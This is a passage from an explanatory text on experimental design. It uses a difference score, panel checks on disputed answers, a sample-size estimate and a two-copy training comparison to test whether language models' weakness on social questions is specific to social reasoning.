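Suppose social accuracy falls from 90% to 75% and non-social accuracy falls from 90% to 77%. The difference between the two losses, D, is 15 − 13 = 2 points, and both losses are large, as we would expect from a general weakness. If non-social accuracy falls only to 88%, D is 13 points, which suggests a problem specific to social questions.

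To test the other two explanations, researchers would have a new panel of people answer every version. If dropping the items whose official answer the panel rejects makes D disappear, the tests were faulty. The researchers would also need social and non-social questions that divide people, such as whether Jay was rude to leave without saying goodbye and whether a bowl in a photograph counts as full. If models are equally unreliable on both kinds, and D is close to zero wherever people agree, then models struggle with questions people disagree about rather than with social reasoning.

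With accuracy around 85% and independent groups, the experiment would need about 1,600 questions in each of the four groups to reliably detect a D of 5 points. Pairing the questions would reduce that number.

Researchers could then test for a shared cause directly by training two copies of one model on the same mathematics problems, with one copy seeing each problem in a single standard form and the other seeing it in many wordings and layouts. If the second copy also became steadier on the questions about Jay, without a matching rise in accuracy on the unaltered versions, at least part of the weakness would be common to both subjects.
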